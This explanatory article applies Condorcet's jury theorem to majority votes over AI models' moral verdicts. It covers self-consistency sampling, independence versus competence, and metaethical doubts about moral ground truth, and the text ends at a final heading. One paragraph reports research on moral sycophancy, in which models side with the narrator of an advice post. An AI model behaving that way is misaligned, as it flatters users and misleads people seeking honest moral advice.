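# Condorcet's jury theorem and majority votes by AI models on moral questions

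## What does Condorcet's jury theorem say, and why apply it to AI moral verdicts?

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about how often a majority vote is right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each member is more likely than not to pick the correct one. If the members err independently, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Political theorists use the theorem to defend democracy, and researchers have also begun to apply it to majority votes among answers from AI models.

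A dying patient asks for his son, who was killed that morning, and the nurse tells him that the son is on his way. In 25 separate conversations, someone asks a language model, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot, whether the lie was wrong or permissible. The model answers "wrong" 16 times and "permissible" 9 times. Each answer is a moral verdict, meaning a choice among fixed options on a question about what is right, wrong, permissible or better. The count shows that the model leans toward "wrong". Whether it also shows anything about the lie depends on facts that aren't in the tally, and Condorcet's theorem is a good way to find out which facts those are.

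### The theorem and its reverse

A voter's competence, written p, is the probability that the voter picks the correct option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for voters who all have the same competence, above 1/2, and whose votes are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) adds the often unstated conditions that there are exactly two options, each voter picks exactly one, and the majority decides. One option must also be correct regardless of how the vote turns out, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions meet that condition.

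With an odd number of voters n, which rules out ties, the probability of a correct majority is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over every h greater than n/2.

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n. Any particular set of h voters has probability pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ of being exactly the ones who are right. Multiplying the individual probabilities like this is legitimate only because the votes are independent. For three voters at p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. That makes 0.648 for the majority, against 0.600 for one voter alone. Larger juries do better still, provided p is on the good side of 1/2:

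| Votes | Correct majority at p = 0.6 | Correct majority at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

The column for p = 0.4 shows the reverse theorem, which Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, describe as the sting in the theorem's tail. When each voter is right 40 percent of the time, the majority becomes less likely to be right as more voters are added. Majority voting amplifies whichever way the voters already lean, whether toward the right answer or the wrong one.

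The majority's probability of being correct approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers, which says that over many independent trials, the share of successes settles near the probability of success in each. If p = 0.6, the share of correct votes in a jury of 25 typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.1, so it falls below one half fairly often. In a jury of 2,500, it typically differs by about 0.01, and a share below one half is extremely unlikely. For any p above 1/2, the share of correct votes in a large enough jury will almost certainly be close enough to p to stay above one half.

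A separate argument is needed to show that each enlargement of the jury helps, not just that accuracy improves in the long run. Two voters added to an odd-sized jury can change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote. They correct a wrong verdict if the correct side is one vote behind and both are right, and they overturn a correct one if that side is one vote ahead and both are wrong. When a jury grows from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the first change has probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and the second has probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096, so the majority's accuracy rises by 0.048, from 0.600 to 0.648. Below p = 1/2, the second change is more likely than the first, and each added pair makes the majority less accurate.

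How quickly the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters depends heavily on p. With 100 voters at p = 0.55, the majority is right with probability a little under 0.85, if a coin settles ties. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that at p = 0.51 even 1,001 voters reach only 0.737. A jury of barely competent voters therefore has to be enormous before it deserves much trust, and if p is estimated at 0.51 but is actually 0.49, the majority is more likely to be wrong than right.

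### What 16 votes to 9 show

P(n) is the chance of a correct majority before anyone has voted. Someone who already has the tally wants to know how likely this particular majority is to be right. Condorcet had a formula for that too, and List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives a more general version of it from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. If the two options start out equally likely, a majority that leads by m votes is right with probability

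pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ).

The strength of the evidence depends only on the lead, which is the number of votes for the majority minus the number against, and not on the size of the jury or the percentage in the majority. List points out the odd consequence that a 507 to 493 split is stronger evidence than a 12 to 0 vote, because its lead is 14 rather than 12.

For the nurse's lie, the lead is 7. If the model's competence on this question is 0.6, the verdict "wrong" is correct with probability 0.945. With competence of 0.55, the probability falls to 0.80. With competence of 0.4, it is only 0.055, so it is more sensible to believe the opposite of the majority verdict. List's general version also takes into account the probability one gave each option before the vote. Someone who initially thought there was a one-in-five chance that the lie was wrong should raise that probability to about 0.81,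 given competence of 0.6.

The tally is informative to someone who knows p, but nobody does. Goodin and Estlund suggest estimating p from the result. In a large independent vote, the winner's share is close to the probability that each voter backs the winner, so a 60 to 40 result means that competence is about 0.60 if the winning answer is right and about 0.40 if it is wrong. The model's 16 votes out of 25 put its competence on the question somewhere near 0.64 or 0.36, and counting more of its votes won't settle which. One has to decide on other grounds which is more believable. Twenty-five votes is also a small enough sample that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 nearly a quarter of the time.

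The formula also requires a voter to be equally good at recognising both options, and a cautious model may well not be. Suppose it answers "wrong" for 80 percent of wrong acts and "permissible" for 55 percent of permissible ones, which is better than chance on both. About 80 percent of its answers should then be "wrong" if the lie is wrong, and about 45 percent if the lie is permissible. The observed 64 percent is roughly midway between the two, so the whole tally shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1. List shows that when competence differs between the two options, the probability that the majority is right no longer depends only on the size of its lead.

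The nine dissenting answers, on the other hand, are not alarming in themselves, because some disagreement is expected among independent, fallible voters. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often an ideal jury looks divided. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time produce a correct majority in more than 99.999 percent of cases, but in about 61 percent of cases at least two of them vote each way. A narrow lead is still weaker evidence than a wide one. With 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before the votes are known, but 0.845 if the split is 8 to 6.

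### More than two options

Many moral questions have more than two possible answers. A question might offer "obligatory", "permissible" and "wrong", or ask which of four actions is best. List and Goodin proved that the theorem extends to such questions if the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The competence condition is then that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, which can be true even if their chance of choosing correctly is well below 1/2.

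Their calculations show how quickly the majority becomes reliable as voters are added. If each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option gets more votes than either of the others with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, 0.692 among 101 and 0.965 among 1,001. The probability rises faster when the runner-up is less popular. With individual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it reaches 0.937 with 51 voters. The reverse result also carries over, so if a wrong option is the most likely single choice, a growing jury converges on it.

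With several options, the result can depend on how the list is worded. If the questioner had divided "wrong" into "somewhat wrong" and "gravely wrong", the 16 votes might have split 8 and 8, and "permissible" would have won with 9, even though the voters' opinions of the lie were the same.

### Many samples or many models

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), choosing one, and repeating. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how it chooses. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all or nearly all of 25 runs would give the same verdict. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so less likely tokens come up more often. One run may then start by considering the patient's comfort and another his right to know, and they may reach different verdicts.

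Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this randomness in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, has a model write out its reasoning on a question many times, then takes the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. In their main experiments they drew 40 samples per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5 percent with a single temperature-zero answer to 74.4 percent with the vote. They hypothesized that sound lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do.

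*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) ranks the method among the simplest and most widely used ways to use extra computation on an answer. It also warns that extra samples entrench the mistake whenever the answer a model favours is incorrect, which is the reverse theorem applied to a single model's samples.

How well majority voting works on moral questions depends largely on whether the errors are spread across different wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30 percent of the time, yet the correct answer still wins the vote because the wrong answers are all different. This can happen in arithmetic, where there are endlessly many wrong numbers. But when a moral question has only two possible verdicts, every error is a vote for the same wrong answer, so a correct answer with 30 percent of the vote loses. Success on mathematics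 is therefore weak evidence that majority voting will help with verdicts such as "wrong" or "permissible".

The other way to assemble a jury is to ask several different models once each and count their answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed such a panel for grading the output of other AI systems, on the grounds that a single judge model's bias affects every grade it gives. Sasahara and colleagues treat both repeated samples and multi-model panels as juries in Condorcet's sense, which is mathematically correct, but the two differ in which of Condorcet's conditions is easier to meet.

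Samples from one model have equal competence because the same system answers the same question under the same settings, but the members of a panel may differ. List and Goodin point to earlier proofs that a version of the theorem still holds when the average competence exceeds 1/2, though a larger panel is then not always better. For example, if two models with competence 0.6 join one with competence 0.9 and all vote independently, the majority is right with probability 0.792, so the strong model would do better alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe an extreme case in which each new member is so much weaker than the last that a huge jury ends up no better than a fair coin. The advantage of a panel is variety, since a quirk in one model's training may be absent from the others.

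### Why anyone would put moral questions to a vote

Unlike arithmetic answers, which can usually be checked independently, moral verdicts have no answer key, so researchers who study models' verdicts use substitutes. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and AI moral judgments, had three people label each item and used their majority as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several models' judgments into a collective one, and notes that human benchmarks introduce their own disagreement, cognitive bias and subjectivity.

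Condorcet's result is tempting here because a majority vote needs no answer key. Wang and colleagues stress that self-consistency requires no human labels and no additional training. If the theorem's conditions held for moral questions, anyone with access to a model could get verdicts better than its usual one by asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer. At p = 0.6, on the figures above, 25 independent votes would raise reliability from 0.60 to about 0.85.

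Better moral verdicts would help people seeking advice, and would help people training models even more. Developers train models partly on examples and partly with rewards, and both require labels that mark some answers as better than others. Majority votes already supply such labels for reasoning tasks. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) surveys methods that train models on their own most consistent answers, or reward them for agreeing with the majority of their own samples. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic also uses its written statement of values for its Claude models directly in training, including for synthetic data and for ranking responses. Wherever a model supplies moral labels for training, voting could be an easy way to improve them, if it does improve them. But if the majority shared a mistake, the next model would be trained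 on it.

### Votes that never meet can still agree for a reason

Votes can be correlated even if the voters never talk to one another, because they can have a common cause, meaning anything that influences several votes at once. Jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and concepts, and may sit in the same overheated room, which makes each of them a little worse at judging the case. If one juror gets the case wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading or the room too hot, and so more likely that the others got it wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of communication. Each of the 25 samples comes from a new conversation that contains none of the other answers, but that alone does not make them independent.

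Goodin and Estlund give the example of the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which opened the way to full-scale war in Vietnam and passed the United States Senate by 88 votes to 2. If the senators had voted independently, this margin would mean that they were right about such matters either 98 percent of the time or 2 percent of the time, and neither is credible. The better explanation is that they all relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's fabrications.

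Votes in an AI jury have many common causes. All 25 samples come from the same trained parameters and respond to the same wording of the question. Describing the nurse as "lying" may push them toward a different verdict than saying she "comforts" the patient. A panel of different models also shares the wording, and its members have probably learned from much of the same text. Some may descend from the same earlier model.

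With an answer key, an investigator can measure how much dependence between votes affects the majority's accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how often each judge model makes each kind of mistake, simulates judges with the same error rates who vote independently, and compares the simulated majority with the real one. The same test on moral verdicts would need an answer key, and the lack of one is what made voting attractive. Agreement within the jury doesn't reveal the problem either. If the votes were independent, 25 voters of competence 0.6 would all be wrong about once in nine billion votes. But a single misleading phrase in the question could make all 25 wrong together, and the tally would look the same as if all 25 were right.

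## Is there a correct moral answer for a majority to find?

Every calculation about the nurse's lie has assumed that one of the two verdicts, "wrong" or "permissible", is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial philosophical premise of jury theorems. Goodin and Estlund attach the same condition to their own use of Condorcet's theorem, which they say favours democracy only if there are true propositions to find in politics. If neither verdict is correct, a voter's competence is undefined, and no number of votes can improve on it.

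The standard of correctness also has to be independent of the vote. Suppose the correct verdict were defined as the one most of the 25 answers supported. The majority would then be certain to be right, but so would a jury of three or one, judged the same way. The voters would also look competent, because on average voters side with the winner more than half the time (64 percent in this vote), even if they vote by coin toss. The Encyclopedia therefore requires a standard that doesn't depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how their votes are combined.

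Constructivists in ethics hold that people make moral facts, for example through shared practices, rather than discover them. The Encyclopedia accepts such facts as the standard of correctness the theorem requires, provided that people made them before the decision. People invented the rules of chess, yet a jury can be right or wrong about whether a move is legal. But if people began to take their moral norms from the majority verdicts of chatbots, those verdicts would help create the standard, and the theorem could no longer show that they are likely to be correct.

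Vague questions cause more trouble in practice. "Was the lie wrong?" could mean whether the nurse broke her profession's code, whether most people would disapprove, or whether she had stronger reasons to tell the truth. All three questions may have definite answers, and the answers may differ. If samples are based on different interpretations, a majority vote combines answers to different questions.

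### Three accounts of a correct verdict

Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) use jury theorems to defend majority rule in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, and they consider three accounts of moral correctness compatible with that defence. According to moral realism, facts about what is morally valuable make moral judgments true or false. If the nurse's lie was wrong, it would have been wrong even in a society where everyone thought it permissible. A vote among AI models would then be an estimate of whether the lie was wrong, and people could check that estimate only by further moral argument.

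Conventionalism treats moral norms as social constructs that vary from place to place, so the correct verdict is the one that follows from a particular community's current norms. Models voting on the nurse's lie would then be answering a question closer to anthropology. The question would have to name a community, since hospitals in different countries may have different norms about giving a dying patient bad news. If it doesn't, the models have to guess one, and they may guess differently.

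Under majoritarianism, when members of a community hold different values but need a common decision, the correct option is the one that is correct from the majority's point of view, within limits that protect minorities from tyranny. A vote among models would then forecast the result of an opinion poll. A real poll would be better evidence, so the main advantage of asking models would be their lower cost.

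*The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth* (List and Spiekermann 2016) builds a jury theorem on the majoritarian idea. Each voter needs to be better than chance only at finding the option that is correct from their own point of view. This suits citizens, whose points of view are the ones that count, but not a model, which isn't a member of the community. Drawing 25 samples from a model doesn't give it 25 points of view in that community.

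### Doubts about moral truth

Some philosophers deny that there is a correct verdict to find. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that researchers who score the ethics of AI systems tacitly assume that there are moral facts people can know, although specialists dispute whether any exist. Non-cognitivists think that "the lie was wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and, like an exclamation, is neither true nor false. Sixteen answers of "wrong" would then be sixteen expressions of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts, but that all of them are false because there are no objective moral values. On a strict reading, "wrong" and "permissible" would both be false, and every voter's competence would be zero.

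LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that if moral realism is false, nobody can benchmark ethics. That conclusion is too strong if a constructed standard is enough, which it is according to the Encyclopedia. The disagreement is partly about words, because LaCroix and Luccioni would say that a benchmark built on a community's norms measures values rather than ethics, and would ask whose values it measures.

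Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes. Simon Blackburn, whom LaCroix and Luccioni list among the anti-realists, holds that people can still speak of moral mistakes on this view, because an attitude can be one that its holder would give up with better information and more careful reflection. A jury then has a correct answer to find about the nurse's lie if only one attitude to it would remain after such improvement, but not if two opposed attitudes would. Relativism, of which conventionalism is one form, is less of an obstacle because the theorem can apply within each community. Juries in different communities may then reach opposite verdicts and both be correct.

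Many moral questions depend partly on facts, such as whether the truth would have frightened the patient in his last hours, or whether he had earlier asked the staff to be honest with him. A vote could improve the answers to these factual questions even if the moral question itself had no correct answer.

Someone who denies moral truth can also still ask for consistent verdicts, and here majority voting has a weakness that more competent voters would not necessarily cure. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, separates correspondence with the facts from coherence among judgments, and shows that coherent voters can produce an incoherent majority. Applied to the nurse, his pattern looks like this:

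| | The patient would have wanted the truth | If he would have wanted the truth, the lie was wrong | The lie was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | True | True | True |
| Model B | True | False | False |
| Model C | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

No single model contradicts itself, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

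### Schamberger's dilemma

The philosopher Christoph Schamberger argues that none of the three accounts rescues the use of Condorcet's theorem to defend democracy. His argument concerns parliaments. It begins with moral realism and runs as follows:

1. If moral facts don't depend on what people think, they don't keep changing, and they don't differ from country to country.
2. If the theorem's conditions hold, a large assembly almost always chooses the correct option.
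3. Large assemblies that vote on the same moral question should therefore almost always agree.
4. They often disagree. Some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs, and others have refused.
5. At least one of the conditions therefore fails, and it is doubtful that legislators are more likely than not to find the correct option.

Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote among 600 independent voters who are each right 55 percent of the time is right more than 99 percent of the time, so two such votes should disagree on fewer than 2 questions in 100.

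One reply to the first step is that the right law may depend on local circumstances. A country where legalising same-sex marriage would provoke a dangerous backlash might be right to wait. Schamberger accepts that circumstances matter, but doubts that they explain most of the differences between countries. He imagines the British parliament and the United States Congress exchanging seats, after their members have lived in the other country long enough to know it. He plausibly conjectures that both would change their new country's policies enormously, even though the circumstances there would be the same.

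Another reply is that democracies are young and may be converging. Schamberger concedes that same-sex marriage is consistent with this, since the number of countries allowing it was growing when he wrote and no parliament had reversed its own decision. But he argues that democracies don't always converge on the truth, citing the many Western states that have restricted immigration and asylum, a trend he thinks most political philosophers would reject.

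The argument is weakest where it moves from "some condition fails" to doubts about competence in particular. Schamberger allows that a different condition may fail. Legislators in one country share newspapers, a national history and party discipline, so 600 of them may hold far fewer than 600 independent opinions. Parliaments also spend their time on contested questions, so a tally of their disagreements leaves out the many questions, such as whether to bring back slavery, on which they would all agree and probably be right.

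This half of the dilemma can be tested more cleanly with models than with parliaments, because two models can receive the same question in the same words. Differences between countries then can't explain a disagreement, unless the question leaves out details that the models fill in differently. Suppose large numbers of independent samples from each model produce opposite majorities. If realism is true and one of the two verdicts is correct, at least one model almost certainly has a competence of no more than one half on that question.

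Agreement between models is less informative. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three leading models agreed with one another about 91 percent of the time on average. This agreement makes them look much more like competent Condorcet juries than the world's parliaments do, but shared training text would produce it whether their answer was right or wrong.

The other half of the dilemma concerns conventionalism and majoritarianism, which make competence easier to achieve because legislators can learn from polls and advisers what their community's norms are and what most people want. But legislators vote for many other reasons, such as their conscience, the national interest as they see it, or the party line. Schamberger argues that the theorem's conditions don't hold for legislators with these other aims. They can't be expected to pick the option that the community's norms or majority would favour,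 and if they know which option that is and vote against it, they aren't voting sincerely for what is correct.

This half is less convincing, because competence is the probability of voting correctly, whatever the voter intends. Suppose 60 percent of a population think that the nurse's lie was permissible. A randomly chosen member who answers from conscience, ignoring public opinion, has a 0.6 probability of agreeing with the majority. A random sample of citizens would therefore meet the majoritarian competence condition. Legislators aren't a random sample, but Schamberger offers no evidence for his view that their consciences rarely match their community's norms. On a yes-or-no question, it would be odd if they matched less than half the time.

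His further objection to both accounts is harder to answer. If a decision is correct when it fits a community's norms, the only way to criticise it is to show that it doesn't fit them. Where most citizens disapprove of same-sex marriage, a majoritarian has to call a ban correct, even if they personally support same-sex marriage. Using such verdicts as training labels could make a model match its society's norms more closely, but couldn't make it more enlightened than that society.

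Most of the sincerity problem disappears with models, which have no seat to keep or party whip to obey. The questioner can also specify the standard, for example by asking what most adults in Ireland would think of the lie, and a survey can then show how often the model is right. But models may still tend to please the person asking. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses 1,391 everyday advice posts to measure how often models side with the narrator, which it calls moral sycophancy. If every sample sides with the narrator, the majority vote estimates the narrator's opinion.

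### Is better than chance a modest assumption?

Goodin and Spiekermann consider the competence condition modest. They reason that people with no information would vote at random, and that a little information should make them slightly better than random. They find it hard to see how people in general could do worse.

David Estlund, Goodin's co-author on the earlier paper, thinks voters can easily do worse than chance. People have more or less systematic views, and a bad system can lead them wrong on one question after another. In a racist or sexist society, voters could easily do worse than a coin flip on every question that involves race or sex. Estlund also points out that if two parties always vote in opposite ways on yes-or-no questions, their probabilities of being right add up to 1, so they can't both be better than chance.

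Models also make systematic errors. Suppose that some comforting lies to dying patients are permissible, and that a model has learned to condemn every lie. It will get nearly all of those cases wrong, although its average accuracy on questions about lying may be excellent. The Encyclopedia points out that competence depends on the class of questions considered. People are plausibly right in most of their judgments overall, but wrong in most judgments of some specific types, such as cases where a lying witness seems honest.

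The case for moral competence is therefore strongest for wide classes of questions. Models have learned from an immense amount of human moral discussion, and much of what people agree on, such as the wrongness of gratuitous cruelty, is hard to doubt. But few people need a vote to settle such questions, and the evidence for competence is weakest on contested ones, where a vote would be most useful. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares human and model judgments on real dilemmas from an online advice forum, reports that the two align less as people disagree more. It adds that people probably depend on moral advice most in these contested cases, since most already know the answer in clear ones.

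Estlund's other objection is that "chance" has no fixed value, because it depends on how someone lists the options. Random choice is right a third of the time with three options, but half the time if the same possibilities are grouped into two. Suppose the lie was wrong, and a model answers "wrong" with probability 0.40, "permissible" with probability 0.35 and "obligatory" with probability 0.25. The model beats chance, and "wrong" would win a large enough vote. If the questioner offers only "wrong" and "not wrong", and the model's opinions stay the same, it answers correctly 40 percent of the time and "wrong" loses a large enough vote. So one can't assume that any reasonable voter must beat chance however the options are listed.

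Both objections show that claims of moral competence need evidence, which is hard to get, but neither proves that people or models are incompetent. *Does This Democracy Work?* (2025) compares the difficulty to a measurement problem in the philosophy of science, and argues that judging whether a democratic procedure tracks the truths of justice is as hard as judging its decisions directly. The same applies to a jury of models, because an evaluator would already need to know the answers to many contested moral questions to certify that a model is right about them more than half the time.

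### What accuracy means on a moral benchmark

Researchers do publish accuracy figures for moral verdicts, so they must use something in place of the missing correct answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgments. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish two tasks that such a match can refer to. A model can predict the distribution of judgments that a given population would make about a question, or it can derive a verdict from the principles of a moral theory by a valid argument. Success at either task doesn't imply success at the other, and Kierans and colleagues find that researchers often measure the first but describe it as the second.

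A verdict can be correct relative to a moral theory whether or not the theory is true. Kant rejected even benevolent lies, so by his theory the nurse fairly clearly acted wrongly. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, might well excuse her. A jury could in principle be competent to judge her by either theory. But Kierans and colleagues report that no shared dataset records what each theory prescribes and what counts as applying it properly, and even a perfect dataset would not show which theory to follow.

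Most studies instead compare models with people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, leading models reach an "accuracy" of 88 or 89 percent on 500 items, meaning that they pick the option chosen by at least two of three annotators that often. The answer key is therefore the verdict of a small Condorcet jury. If the annotators were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of being right, the key would be right on 64.8 percent of the items. A model that matched it on 88 percent could then be right on as few as 53 percent, if it departed from the key only where the key was right, or as many as 77 percent, if it departed only where the key was wrong.

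A more elaborate method infers the answer key and the annotators' reliability together. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) does this with more than 250,000 annotations of the moral values that people found in online texts and news. The method looks for the combination of true labels and individual error rates that best explains who agreed with whom. Agreement alone can't identify that combination, because in a two-way choice, reversing every true label and turning every good annotator into a bad one would explain the data equally well. The researchers break the tie with a weak prior assumption that annotators identify each category correctly more often than not. With two categories, an annotator's expected accuracy before any data is 80 percent. That may be sensible for recognising which values a text expresses, but because the method assumes the competence condition, its results can't show that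 the condition holds.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* measures how closely the spread of a model's judgments on 1,618 dilemmas matches the spread of human judgments, rather than assuming each dilemma has a single correct answer. Majority voting can make a model worse by this standard. If 60 percent of people think a particular lie is permissible, a model that says so in 60 percent of its samples matches them exactly, but reporting only the majority verdict leaves out the other 40 percent.

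Some evaluators assess a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. They often use "moral competence" to mean the ability to reach acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons, which is different from a voter's probability of being correct. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares models with members of the public on five abilities, including identifying the morally important features of a case and weighing them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that this approach still takes its standard from people, in this case ethicists, and so doesn't extend to settings where people hold different values.

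Condorcet's formula does not account for voters' reasons, but those reasons matter when using a benchmark score to predict how a model will answer new questions. Two judges who condemn the same act, one for the harm and the other for the broken promise, may disagree about a broken promise that harms no one. In a *Nature* paper summarised by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that moral competence, in the sense of judging for good reasons, is probably the best evidence that a model will behave well morally at scale.

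All these methods can show that a voter is better than chance at matching a reference. To conclude that it is also better than chance at finding moral truth, one must assume that the reference is close enough to that truth on the questions at issue. Collecting more human labels can't establish this, because any prejudice the model shares with the annotators raises its score. If slaveholders had written the labels, for example, a model could have got a perfect score by defending slavery.

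An anti-realist may answer that there is no moral truth beyond what people accept, so data on what they accept are as close as anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring ethical facts when they are measuring sociological ones. The objection is to how results are described, so a study can avoid it by reporting them as agreement with a named group of people.

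The consistency of a model's moral verdicts can be measured without a reference answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* checks whether a model's verdicts on 1,267 scenarios stay the same when the options are reordered, and tests separately whether its reading of fables matches a reference moral. If exactly one option is correct, a model that changes its verdict after the reordering has been wrong at least once, whichever option that is, but a model that keeps its verdict may have been right both times or wrong both times.

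## What does a vote over many samples from one model converge to?

With the model, the question and the sampling settings fixed, the 25 answers about the nurse's lie are independent, even though common causes such as a shared model and wording usually make votes dependent. Only the random choice of tokens differs between samples. The model has a definite probability of answering "wrong", perhaps 0.64, and each new conversation is a fresh draw with that probability, so someone who knew the figure would learn nothing about the tenth answer from the first nine.

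Fresh samples are therefore independent given the question. They look dependent only to someone who doesn't know which question the model was asked. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on half of a set of questions and 0.4 on the other half, and someone samples two answers to a randomly chosen question. The first is right with probability 0.65. If it is right, the question is probably one of the easier ones, so the chance that the second is right rises to about 0.75. But for someone who knows the question, that chance is 0.9 or 0.4, whether or not the first answer was right.

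Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested whether a model's samples on a given problem are independent. They used released records of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five separate runs. If anything besides the problem itself made the samples in a run correlated, the model's success rate on a given problem would vary between runs by more than chance, but it barely did. The correlation between samples on a given problem was about 0.0007, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the samples are always right or wrong together. Across the whole set of problems the correlation was 0.40, nearly all of it because some problems were harder than others.

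This kind of independence holds for fresh samples from an unchanged model, but not for successive answers in one conversation, where each verdict becomes part of the input for the next, or for samples from a service that replaces the model between calls. Within those limits, repeated sampling automatically satisfies Condorcet's independence condition on each question. The competence condition must then also hold on each question, and average accuracy over many questions can't show that it does.

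### Voting returns the modal answer

A vote over many samples from one model converges to the model's modal answer, the one it is most likely to give, whether that answer is right or wrong. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability by the law of large numbers, so the modal answer wins unless two answers are exactly tied for most probable.

If the model answers "wrong" about the nurse's lie with probability 0.64, a majority vote of 25 samples returns "permissible" about 7 percent of the time, and a vote of 1,000 practically never does. The larger vote is better evidence of how the model tends to answer, but it is better evidence of whether the lie is wrong only if there is a separate reason to think the model's tendency is correct.

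Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, calculate how quickly a vote settles on the modal answer. With two options, if the modal answer has probability p, the chance that a vote of b samples returns the other answer is at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵇ.

For p = 0.9, the number in the outer brackets is 0.6, so nine samples bring the chance down to about 1 percent. For p = 0.6, it is 0.98, and even 100 samples only guarantee a chance below 13 percent. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so voting converges on a wrong answer as fast as on a right one, which is why Li and Long call it a "mode amplifier".

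As the number of samples grows, the vote's chance of being right tends to 1 on each question whose modal answer is correct and to 0 on the others. Accuracy over a set of questions therefore tends to the share whose modal answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. For the model with competence 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, that share is 50 percent if each question has two options. Accuracy tends to 100 percent, as in Condorcet's theorem, only if the modal answer is correct on every question.

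When a question has more than two options, the most common answer can have well under half the votes. The small Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the 500 mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45 percent. More than half of the problems that the vote got right were ones the model usually got wrong. The correct answer could still win on those problems because the model's errors were scattered over many different numbers.

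When moral questions offer only "wrong" and "permissible" as answers, incorrect votes cannot scatter across several options, so the ceiling on the majority vote's accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's competence is above one half.

### Independence or competence, but rarely both

The same difficulty affects human voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers, in late 2007, whether a recession is coming. The advisers never confer, but they all rely on the same data, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and on the same mistaken assumptions. If one adviser is wrong, the others probably are too.

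The advisers' votes are independent only given the particular problem they face, including everything that influences more than one of them. But given that problem, they aren't competent. Each may be right about most economic questions and still have much less than an even chance of being right about this one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. A description of the voters' task that includes every common cause makes independence plausible, but some tasks described this fully will mislead most voters. A vaguer description, such as "a yes-or-no question about the economy", makes competence plausible but independence less so. The tension arises because realistic sets of problems nearly always include some misleading ones. The two conditions are still logically compatible, since voters could in principle be competent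 on every problem they might face.

Votes are most strongly correlated when they are repeated samples from one model. Advisers have private as well as shared sources of information, but samples differ only in their random choice of tokens. For a given question, everything else that affects whether the model answers correctly is the same for every sample.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which a government would get better advice from one economist than from the majority of a very large group. Half the problems are easy and half are difficult, and each economist is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. Each economist is therefore right 74 percent of the time overall, well above the one-half threshold in Condorcet's theorem. But the majority is right on all the easy problems and wrong on all the difficult ones, so its accuracy is only 50 percent.

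### A theorem that allows for misleading questions

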